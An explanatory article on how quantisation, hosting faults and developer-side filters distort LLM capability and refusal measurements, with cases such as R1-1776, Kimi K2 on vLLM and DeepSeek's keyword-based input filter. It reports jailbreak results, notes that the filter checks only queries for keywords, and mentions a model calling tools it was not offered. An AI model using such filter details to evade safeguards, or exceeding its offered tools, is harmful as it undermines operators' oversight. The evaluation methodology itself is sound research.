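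Below that level, the number of bits is a poor guide to performance. Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models, keeps the more sensitive parts of R1 at higher precision, and its 2.7-bit copy beats the 3.8-bit one on average. A plain, nominally 2-bit copy of V3-0324, a DeepSeek model of the same size, did much worse despite using slightly more bits than Unsloth's 2.7-bit copy. Its AIME score fell from 57.9 to 31.3.

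Smaller reasoning models follow a similar pattern. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) calls 4-bit weights nearly lossless for DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, although the 8B model lost 3.4 points on average with AWQ. At 3 bits, both the 8B and 70B models lost more than 7%. A later revision of *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) reports that well-tuned quantized copies of the distilled models kept over 99% of their accuracy on average, except the smallest ones at 4 bits.

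Reduced precision tends to hurt performance more on harder tasks. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that going from 16 bits to 3 lowered one reasoning model's AIME score from 45.6 to 30.0, but lowered its score on MATH, an easier test, by only about two points. The 3-bit copies also wrote answers about a fifth longer, so a tight limit on reply length would cut off more of their answers and lower their scores further.

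Quantizing a model to 4 bits can make it worse at handling long documents. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on finding facts in very long inputs, reasoning about whole books and writing longer texts. The 8-bit copies lost less than one point on average. The 4-bit copies lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4, the default 4-bit method in Hugging Face's software. The effect varied widely between models. When the models had to retrieve facts from long inputs in 26 languages, NF4 lowered Llama-3.1 70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen-2.5 72B's by 0.6. The losses were generally larger in other languages than in English.

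Lower precision can also cause many more errors while barely changing a benchmark's final score. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models handled simulated customer-service cases by calling software tools. Gemma-4-31B solved 66.7% of the telecoms cases at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its calls that went to tools that weren't on the list it was given rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score changed little because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per case, and the model usually recovered. With only two failures allowed, the gap would have been 16.7 points. The Qwen-3.6 models rarely made this mistake at either precision.

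### Effects on refusals

Testers who check only a quantised copy's accuracy or fluency can miss a change in its refusals. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared text quality and refusals for quantised copies of six models with up to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest falls were in very small models. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports medical tests of both medical and general models. Of these models, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy best at 4 bits, but its refusal rate on unethical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%.

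Refusals can also become more frequent. Kaya gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts, and it complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at spotting harm. By contrast, Kadadekar's AWQ copy of the same Llama model refused over 20 points fewer harmful requests. The two studies used different prompts as well as different methods, so we can't attribute the contradiction to the rounding alone.

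Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Shuffled rounding errors and random noise of equal size changed refusals by a few points in either direction, but by almost nothing on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The effect therefore depends on which weights went up and which went down, and every new quantised file could behave differently. Kaya's `Q4_K_M` copies showed no clear shift, and in Kadadekar's six models that format changed refusals by less than three points.

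Part of a reported change may come from how testers count refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) covers eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Refusals appeared to fall by 4.7 points at 4 bits when the team counted them with a keyword search, but harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points after they corrected the estimate with human labels. The two figures can differ because some replies neither refuse the request nor help with it.

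### Perplexity's R1-1776

The best-documented case of a company serving a quantised copy that behaved differently from the version it had evaluated involves R1-1776. Perplexity, an AI search company, made R1-1776 by retraining R1 models to answer questions about subjects the Chinese government censors. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 70B version, which descends from DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, but not the 671B version.

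They forced the start of the model's chain of thought so that it would go on to list topics it should avoid, instead of using a fixed list of questions. The model then wrote six requests about each new topic and responded to them. If it refused at least half the time, they counted the topic as forbidden and used it as a starting point for further searches.

With 8-bit weights, R1-1776 refused ten groups of topics that it didn't refuse in BF16. The 8-bit copy immediately closed its chain of thought and declined when asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, while the BF16 copy described the protests. Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals through Perplexity's API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was serving a quantised copy, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

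This is surprising, since most studies find that 8-bit copies behave like the original. Rounding might have erased part of Perplexity's retraining. In the four-weight block above, an 8-bit copy would often lose a change of 0.002, and retraining may consist of many changes that small. Nobody has tested this explanation for R1-1776. The study lists topics, not refusal rates on a shared set of prompts, so we can't use it to work out how much more often the 8-bit copy refused. The results do show that anyone who tested Perplexity's API at the time could have wrongly concluded that the retraining had failed.

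### Quantised files that do not work at all

Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 327 downloadable model files on programming tasks, 305 from Ollama's official library and 22 from Hugging Face users. Seven of the official files (2.3%) solved no more than 6 of 164 tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with at most 4 billion parameters. They ran at normal speed and some of their answers began fluently, so a tester might not have suspected that the file was faulty.

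Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the developers' original weights and got exactly the same numbers, which rules out corruption. Ollama's library had used a recipe without calibration. When Patodiya added calibration to the 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, its score rose from 0 to between 106 and 113 tasks, compared with 132 for the library's 4-bit version. Calibration at least partly fixed four of the five files. But the uncalibrated recipe had worked on the 1.5B model from the same family, so the recipe alone isn't enough to predict which files will fail.

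Two of the Hugging Face files did badly for another reason, the lack of a chat template. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101.

Failures like these can lead to false conclusions about a model. An earlier study, SynConfRoute, measured 0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at 2 bits through Ollama and attributed this to the low precision. Patodiya hasn't confirmed that SynConfRoute used the same file, but if it did, the missing calibration largely caused the 0% result.

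### Disclosed and undisclosed quantisation

When a host states the numerical precision it uses, as NVIDIA does for Kimi K3, a tester can at least report it. If the host doesn't state it, the test result can't support a claim about the released weights unless the tester compares the outputs with those of a trusted copy.

Even a stated precision can be ambiguous. "FP8" means native weights for R1 but a quantised copy for a model released in BF16, and "4-bit" could refer to AWQ or NF4. The label may also leave out the KV cache, where the engine stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. A host could compress only this cache and truthfully say that it served the original weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful prompts with an uncompressed cache, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit one.

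### When a quantised copy is a fair stand-in

An 8-bit copy of a model, or a well-made 4-bit copy of a large model, normally gets average scores close to the original's on short tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. If a 4-bit copy of R1 scores 75% on AIME, that is good evidence that R1 is strong at competition mathematics, but not that it is worse than a rival that scores 77%.

A 4-bit copy's failures on long documents, in languages other than English or in long chains of tool calls are much weaker evidence about the original model. The tester should repeat a sample of the failed tests at native precision before attributing the failures to the original. The same applies to any poor result from a 2-bit or 3-bit copy.

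Claims about refusals and censorship need a direct comparison even at 8 bits, as R1-1776 shows, and a few contrasting replies aren't enough. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. Abbas and colleagues found that with one common 8-bit method, rearranging the prompts that the computer processed together could change about as many answers as quantisation did.

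The tester should therefore run a paired test on a few hundred prompts and count the changes in each direction. Of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 went from compliance to refusal at 4 bits and 13 went the other way. The net change of 41 prompts is the 10-point shift, and a split that uneven would almost never happen by chance. A tester who can't run the flagship can rent access to it at native precision for that half of the comparison, provided the host discloses what it serves.

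## How third-party hosts change results with the same weights

A host can load the developer's exact weights at native precision and still return worse answers than the developer does. The fault may be anywhere in the serving stack, the software and hardware that run the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, says bugs and instability at hosts are the biggest source of evaluation errors. Many of these faults produce no error message, so the tester gets a full set of results with no sign of a problem.

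### A chat-template fault in Kimi K2

Models that work as agents use tools such as web search. The model writes the tool's name and the request details in a fixed format, and a parser turns that text into a structured call that other software can carry out. Like the chat template, the parser has to match the format the model learned in training.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a developer ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine and sent it about 4,000 test requests. Moonshot had already put the same requests to its own service.

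| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

In the first run, Kimi K2 answered most requests with ordinary text. Someone who saw only those replies would have concluded that the model rarely uses a tool when it should.

To find the cause, the developer formatted the prompts outside vLLM and sent the finished text to an endpoint that doesn't apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template. Kimi's template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only if the engine passes an option called `add_generation_prompt`. For security reasons, vLLM passes only the options that a model's formatting code lists by name. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all argument, so vLLM silently dropped it. The prompts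 therefore stopped after the user's message, and the model often carried on the conversation in plain text.

Moonshot fixed this by naming the option in a configuration file on Hugging Face, without changing the weights. Two testers could therefore have got very different results from the same weights if one downloaded the files before the fix and the other after it.

The developer found another fault in conversations that already contained tool calls. Messages with these calls often had no text, and vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template could handle only plain text, so it copied the list's code into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

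The parser also discarded some good calls. Kimi K2 is supposed to label a call in the form `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser found the tool's name by splitting the label at the full stop. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead, especially if earlier messages used labels in another style, and the parser failed and dropped the whole call. Moonshot's own service avoids the problem by rewriting old labels before passing them to the model.

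After the template fixes, the number of valid calls rose more than fourfold, although the article gives the new total as 1,007 in one place and 971 in another. Some of the remaining invalid calls were for tools that weren't included in the request, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent. Moonshot's perfect record therefore depends partly on the Enforcer, and a host that ran the weights correctly but without an Enforcer would still produce some invalid calls.

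OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have similar problems. OpenAI trained them on its own conversation format, harmony, and OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that wrongly formatted prompts will at the very least make tool calling worse. In one developer's test, published on DEV Community, gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service generated a tool call but returned it as text in the reply, where an agent program wouldn't look for it. The same test worked on a local copy in Ollama.

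### Settings that never reach the model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, in August 2025. Within days, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran it on AIME 2025 through several hosts, 32 times each, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) gives the median scores from that comparison and from an update on 20 August.

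| Host | First results (%) | 20 August (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3 |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | – |

The gap between 93.3% and 80% on AIME is only four questions. CompactifAI's score probably isn't due to a serving fault, because the company sells heavily compressed versions of models. Azure's score did come from a serving fault. Lucas Pickup of Microsoft confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium. A tester who asked for high effort would have received fluent answers that were wrong slightly more often. Microsoft fixed the fault within days, and Azure's score rose to match the leaders.

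Willison had no explanation for Amazon's result, and Amazon also trailed outside mathematics. The blogger ndurner reported in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's Bedrock was at one point 6.3 points behind the best host on GPQA-Diamond and 4.9 points behind on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

Epoch AI later saw the same symptom on Bedrock that had appeared on Azure. When it sent requests to gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock through the aggregator OpenRouter, the model performed equally well at low, medium and high effort, because the correct setting wasn't reaching Bedrock from OpenRouter. Customers who used Bedrock directly may not have had this problem. A tester can check for it by running a few hard questions at low and high effort and comparing the lengths of the replies.

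Hosts can also ignore or override the sampling settings. After releasing Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI received many reports of odd benchmark scores. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of them to wrong sampling settings. In response, Moonshot made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. A top-p of 0.95 means the engine draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

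The wrong temperature may barely affect a multiple-choice score. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%, which is within the noise for a test of 198 questions. Refusal rates can be more sensitive. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

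Suppose a model's reply to a prompt can begin with only two tokens, one that leads to a refusal (probability 0.3) and one that leads to compliance (0.7). At temperature 1, the model refuses 30% of the time. At 0.5, the refusal rate is $0.09/(0.09+0.49)$, or about 16%. At temperature zero, the engine always picks the more likely token, so the model never refuses. A host that ignored the tester's temperature and used zero instead could therefore make a model that refuses fairly often appear never to refuse, or always to refuse if the refusal token were the more likely one.

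### Cut-off replies and failed requests

Epoch AI tested how much the choice of host matters by running GPQA-Diamond on five open-weight models through many hosts. It kept everything else constant and averaged four runs for each. The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. Scores differed between hosts for every model, but by more for some models than others.

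Many points were lost to request errors and incomplete replies rather than to the model's reasoning. Several hosts rejected requests with rate-limit errors because too many were arriving. This happened most with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, and the hosts mainly affected included DeepInfra, Parasail and SiliconFlow. AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (when reached through OpenRouter) sometimes returned replies that were empty or cut off well before the length limit. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when Epoch AI had asked for more. A few replies ran past Epoch AI's ten-minute timeout, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it reached the length limit.

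Epoch AI dropped Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras from the comparison because their stated token limits were too low. It found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens per reply to do GPQA-Diamond properly, and these hosts allowed fewer. A tester who used one of them without checking the limit would have got a misleadingly low score.

Counting failed requests as wrong answers is a reasonable way to compare hosts, since a customer gets nothing from a failed request, but it is a poor way to measure a model. If a model would answer 80% of the questions correctly and the host fails on a random 10% of them, the reported score is 72%. Epoch AI doesn't score this way on its public benchmarking hub, where it normally resolves all errors before publishing.

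Testers can leave out requests that failed because of rate limits, since those errors have little to do with how hard a question is. But leaving out cut-off replies would make the model look better than it is, because models tend to reason longest about the hardest questions. The tester has to repeat those requests with a higher output limit or on another host.

OpenRouter paid for the credits Epoch AI used on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. The findings include a fault in OpenRouter's own connection to Bedrock, so there is no obvious sign that the sponsorship softened them. With only four runs per host, small differences in scores are weak evidence that the hosts differ.

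Epoch AI also found that hosts served newer models such as GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established ones such as Qwen3. New releases usually come with bugs that hosts and engine developers fix over the following weeks. Many testers publish during those weeks. A report from a model's first fortnight is the most likely to contain a host's mistakes, and few people repeat the test after the host fixes them.

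### Reasoning lost between tool calls

An agent may make dozens of tool calls in one task, and a reasoning model generates reasoning before each one. To continue its plan, the model needs that earlier reasoning as well as the tools' results. The host has to return the reasoning with each reply, and the tester's program has to send it back with the next request. If either step fails, the next request will include the model's earlier tool calls and their results but not the reasoning behind them.

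MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, measured the effect on its open-weight model M2.

| Test | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (simulated customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (finding information online) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

The 23-point loss on Tau² is larger than most of the quantisation losses in the previous section. The effect on programming is less clear. The table shows a loss of only about two points, but Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes a later ablation by MiniMax in which software engineering was among the worst-affected tasks. All of these measurements come from MiniMax.

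In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, MiniMax blames the problem on OpenAI's Chat Completions, the most widely used API format, which has no standard way to send reasoning back. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its guide and explains that gpt-oss models can call tools in the middle of their chain of thought and need that chain sent back to them until they reach a final answer. Some hosts put the reasoning in a field called `reasoning` and others in `reasoning_content`. A test program that reads only one of these fields can lose the reasoning from hosts that use the other, without any error, and the tester is then partly at fault.

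### How much hosts differ in 2026

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began publishing an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each endpoint with a reference deployment that the company runs itself from the official weights. The index uses three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and 25 questions about long documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company runs the tool-calling test three times and the other two tests ten times each. It then divides the endpoint's score on each test by the reference's score and averages the three ratios. An endpoint that matches the reference gets 100%.

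The average can hide where a fault is. On the tool-calling test, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. If such an endpoint matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{22}{37} + 1 + 1\right) \approx 86\%$$

Someone studying the model's scientific knowledge could use that endpoint safely, while someone studying it as an agent would get badly distorted results.

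In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference. Novita scored 93%, Cerebras 92%, Groq 90%, Together AI 81% and Google Vertex 78%. The two lowest are below 86%, so either their tool calling was even worse than in the example or they also lost points elsewhere. Amazon Bedrock, which had the lowest AIME score in the August 2025 update, was at the top with 104%. The extra four points are probably noise, since Bedrock presumably hasn't improved on OpenAI's weights. Together AI fell from joint first on AIME to second from last on this index. The tests are different, but a host's good result in one year doesn't guarantee a good one in the next.

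For other models, the hosts agree much more closely. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* puts all 11 hosts between 95% and 101% of the reference score, and most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro also matched the reference. For GLM-5.2, however, the endpoints with the lowest output limits scored half the reference or less on Humanity's Last Exam because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning.

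Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 17 endpoints from 16 companies, with prices that differ by a factor of 25. Some have a context window of a million tokens, others only 262,000. Only six of the endpoint names include a precision (FP8, FP4 or NVFP4). Baseten offers two endpoints for the model, so even a report that names the model and the host may not identify which endpoint the tester used.

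The index probably understates the problems an ordinary tester would meet. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis selects the highest reasoning mode and the longest output that each endpoint supports. A tester who leaves these at the host's defaults may get worse results. The index also doesn't test refusals or other safety behaviour, so an endpoint that scores 100% could still differ from the reference in how it handles these.

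### Moonshot's tests for hosts

Moonshot publishes tests for checking hosts. The requests in the vLLM case came from the earlier one, the K2 Vendor Verifier, which compares a host's tool calls with those of Moonshot's service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts it for another testing program and contains 2,000 of the conversations, with a record of what Moonshot's service did in each. In one, a user chats about a wallpaper image while the model has a search tool available. Moonshot's service replied without searching, so if a host's copy searches at that point, it counts against the host.

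The verifier scores these decisions with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that came where Moonshot's service also made one. Recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host matched. After the fixes, the vLLM copy had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%. Since it made 1,325 calls, about 1,086 of them must have coincided with Moonshot's, out of roughly 1,274 that Moonshot's service made. The F1 score is then

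$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8196 \times 0.8524}{0.8196 + 0.8524} \approx 0.836$$

A host that called tools at random on a third of the requests would score about 0.33. Even a perfect host would be unlikely to reach 1, because random sampling makes the same model's decisions vary between runs. EvalScope gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark for Kimi K2 Thinking.

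F1 measures only whether the model called a tool, so the verifier separately checks whether each call fits the tool's declared format. The vLLM copy's F1 would pass comfortably, but 24% of its calls were invalid.

In April 2026 Moonshot released a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. Each part of the verifier is meant to expose a particular kind of fault.

| Check | What it is meant to catch | Score of Moonshot's own API |
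|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Sampling settings that the host doesn't enforce | – |
| OCRBench | Basic faults in handling images | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Cache faults and quantisation damage in long replies | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | Wrong decisions to call tools, and invalid calls | – |
| SWE-Bench | Faults in complete coding tasks | – |

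A host has to pass pre-verification before the other checks count. The AIME check allows replies of up to 98,304 tokens because some faults don't appear in short ones. Moonshot hasn't published the SWE-Bench check, which depends on its own test environment. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so a host can run it more easily than a university group can.

Few published results by host accompany these tests. In figures cited by ndurner, the worst host for Kimi K2 was 38.45 points less similar to the official service, and the gap for a DeepSeek V3.1 model reached 19.08 points. Moonshot said in 2026 that it would maintain a public leaderboard.

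Moonshot also sells the service it uses as the standard. Its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the verifier as a way to choose between hosts and promotes the official API as much better at tool calling, citing a test by the company Andon Labs. The F1 score can't show that a rival is better, because it treats every departure from Moonshot's decisions as an error. Since Moonshot's service rewrites labels and blocks invalid calls, a rival can lose points for lacking these additions even if it runs the weights correctly.

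The underlying complaint still seems justified. The vLLM developer, working independently of Moonshot's sales, found real faults and could explain each of them. Artificial Analysis, which uses its own copy of the model as the reference, also found large differences between hosts. But in its Kimi K3 figures, Moonshot's service scores 100%, the same as two other hosts and one point below two more, so these figures are not evidence that customers have to buy from Moonshot to get the model's full accuracy.

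### When a serving fault looks like the model's behaviour

The comparisons so far mostly measure accuracy, where a serving fault usually makes the model look less capable. In a study of refusals or misconduct, the same fault can make the behavior look more or less common.

A host that returns many empty replies could make a model look more dangerous in one study and safer in another, depending on how each study scores them. An empty reply counts as a failure to refuse if the tester finds refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", but it counts as safe if a judge model classifies each reply as harmful or not. Cut-off replies are even harder to interpret, because if the host stops a reply during the chain of thought, the tester can't see whether the model would have refused.

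Tool-calling faults can look like misconduct. On vLLM, Kimi K2 tried to use tools it hadn't been offered, which can make an agent seem to be exceeding its authority. The weights do produce this behaviour, so a report could fairly attribute it to the released model, but not to Moonshot's service, where the Enforcer prevents it. In other cases the weights may not be responsible. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning might repeat a step or drop a constraint it had accepted, and a tester could mistake this for carelessness or even deceit.

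There is little direct evidence on how hosting affects safety test results. ndurner ran security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller OpenAI model, on a consumer graphics card with Hugging Face's software and on a data-centre processor with vLLM. The results sometimes differed by ten points or more. Since both the hardware and the software changed, we can't tell which caused the difference, but a difference of that size could reverse a comparison between two models.

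Testers can catch many of these problems by reading a sample of the raw replies and counting those that are empty, cut off or garbled. They should report these separately instead of scoring them. Suppose a tester sends 500 harmful prompts, gets 40 unusable replies and finds that the model refused 230 of the other 460. The refusal rate among usable replies is 50%. Across all 500 prompts, the rate would be 46% if the model would have complied with all 40 of the others, and 54% if it would have refused them all. Whether the model refuses less often than a rival with a 52% rate therefore depends on how it would have answered those 40 prompts.

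## How the developer's own service differs from the downloadable weights

A tester who distrusts third-party hosts might use the developer's own service instead. This avoids many of the faults described in the previous section, since the developer knows its own chat template and settings. But the developer adds things that aren't in the download, such as filters, and can change the model behind a name at any time.

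### What a developer adds around its model

A system prompt that tells the model to stay out of politics will raise its refusal rate on political questions, while one that tells it to play a frank expert may lower the rate on dangerous questions. App users normally can't see the developer's system prompt, and testers who write their own have to check that the model supports one. NVIDIA lists system-prompt support as new in R1-0528, so a test that gave the January model a system prompt used it outside its recommended setup.

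An input filter checks the user's message, and an output filter checks the reply. Both usually add refusals, because they replace an answer with a fixed apology. They can also lower the measured refusal rate if the service returns an error for a blocked prompt and the tester leaves errors out of the count.

Web search adds retrieved text to the prompt. A model that avoids a subject when answering from memory may summarise a news article about it, though search results full of warnings could make it less likely to discuss the subject. Hiding the chain of thought can make a model look safer, as it did for R1 on HarmBench.

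The effect of a filter on refusals is easy to write down. Suppose the model itself refuses a share $r$ of the prompts, and the filter blocks a share $b$ of the remaining replies. The service's refusal rate is then

$$R = r + (1-r)\,b$$

DeepSeek's filter raised R1's refusal rate on risky questions from 5.6% to 27.3%, so it blocked about 23% of the replies that weren't already refusals. Someone who tested only the service would measure 27.3% and couldn't work out the model's own refusal rate, $r$, because an unfiltered model that refused 27.3% of the questions would give the same result.

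### DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek's filter checks only the user's query for keywords, so DeepSeek-V3 never reviews a harmful reply to a query that contains no listed keyword.

The supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), prints the review instructions, which contain eleven standards. Several cover subjects that most safety tests include, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Broader standards require replies to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", avoid harsh criticism or mockery, and not teach people how to bypass network restrictions. The same filter can therefore affect tests of both political censorship and dangerous advice.

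DeepSeek also repeated its risky questions with jailbreak instructions from a collection of 2,232 such instructions. The percentages in the table come from *DeepSeek-R1* and are shares of all replies.

| System | Unsafe, plain question | Rejected, plain question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
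| V3, no filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |

R1 gives the most unsafe replies in both tests without its filter, but fewer than any of the three American models with it. Both rankings are correct, but only the second compares complete services, because the American models' figures include the effects of whatever filters their developers run. A report that compared R1's 85.9% with o1's 12.1% would be comparing a set of weights with a complete service.

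Jailbreak prompts lowered the filtered service's rate of unsafe replies from 8.5% to 4.3%, presumably because they contained more of the listed keywords and so triggered review of more conversations. A tester who used only jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's service would have measured mostly the filter.

The filter also blocks some safe answers. On the plain questions, the share of replies that were neither unsafe nor rejected fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, so about five of the 21.7 points of extra rejections replaced answers the judge considered safe. On questions about crime, that share fell by about eight points.

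The filter also raises R1's HarmBench score, from 35.0 to 89.3 with the chain of thought included and from 58.0 to 96.3 with it hidden. DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on this test largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so even the unfiltered score of 35.0 is a poor measure of how readily the weights help with violence or crime.

DeepSeek's table also gives R1 an average of 85.9 over six safety benchmarks "without considering the risk control system". Only the HarmBench score differs from those used in the filtered average. DeepSeek took four of the other five scores from an outside leaderboard and gives only one figure for each, so the average is not a reliable measure of the unfiltered weights.

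### The censorship of R1 by access route

Companies have a legal reason to filter political content in China. According to ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*, the government can hold them liable for illegal content on their services even if they didn't know it was illegal. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, call compliance with these rules "a unique and complex challenge" for AI services.

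Journalists tested DeepSeek's chatbot within days of R1's release. In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, written for the German broadcaster DW, Li (2025) found it evasive on subjects that the Communist Party considers sensitive. Reporters at Wired magazine asked the app how the authorities treat Chinese journalists who cover sensitive topics, and R1 began a long answer that mentioned censorship and detention. Shortly before it finished, the app removed the answer and suggested talking about mathematics, coding or logic instead. A tester who saved only the final message would have recorded a refusal, although the model had written most of an answer.

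Wired also tried R1 through the host Together AI and on one of its own computers with Ollama. The deletions stopped, as expected, since the filter runs on DeepSeek's service. But the model still tended to give answers in line with the Chinese government's position.

In the same week, Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune, in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, that a local copy answered questions about Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. It also answered a question about President Xi, "unlike the online R1". The local copy was the 8B distilled model, which at that time was a retrained Llama. It differed from the online R1 in both model and access route, so the comparison can't show whether the censorship was all in the app.

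Tests of R1 itself show that some censorship remains in the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studies the censorship that persists when R1 runs locally, and the refusals on Falun Gong that CrowdStrike recorded came from the downloaded 671B model.

There are no good figures for how much of the app's political censorship came from the model's weights and how much from the service around them. DeepSeek's own comparison doesn't help, because its questions cover discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, but not Chinese politics. A tester would have to put the same political questions to DeepSeek's service and to a private copy of the same checkpoint, with the same settings, several times each.

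The tester should also record each reply as it arrives. If an answer appears and then vanishes, the service removed it. Identical apologies in response to very different questions also suggest a filter. If the model reasons its way to a refusal in its chain of thought, the refusal more likely comes from the weights, though a hidden system prompt could also produce it.

### What tests of the app, the API and the weights can answer

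A test of the app shows what its users encounter, including the filters, any search results and the developer's default settings. This is the right test for a school deciding whether pupils should use DeepSeek.

An API test is for companies that want to build on the developer's service, and its results don't automatically apply to the app. In the summer of 2026, DeepSeek updated V4-Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, to V4-Flash-0731. The new version had the same architecture and size but new post-training, the stage that shapes how a model responds to requests. According to the Chinese change log, DeepSeek (2026), the update applied to the API but not to the app or website. For a time, anyone comparing the API with the app would have been comparing different checkpoints as well as different filters.

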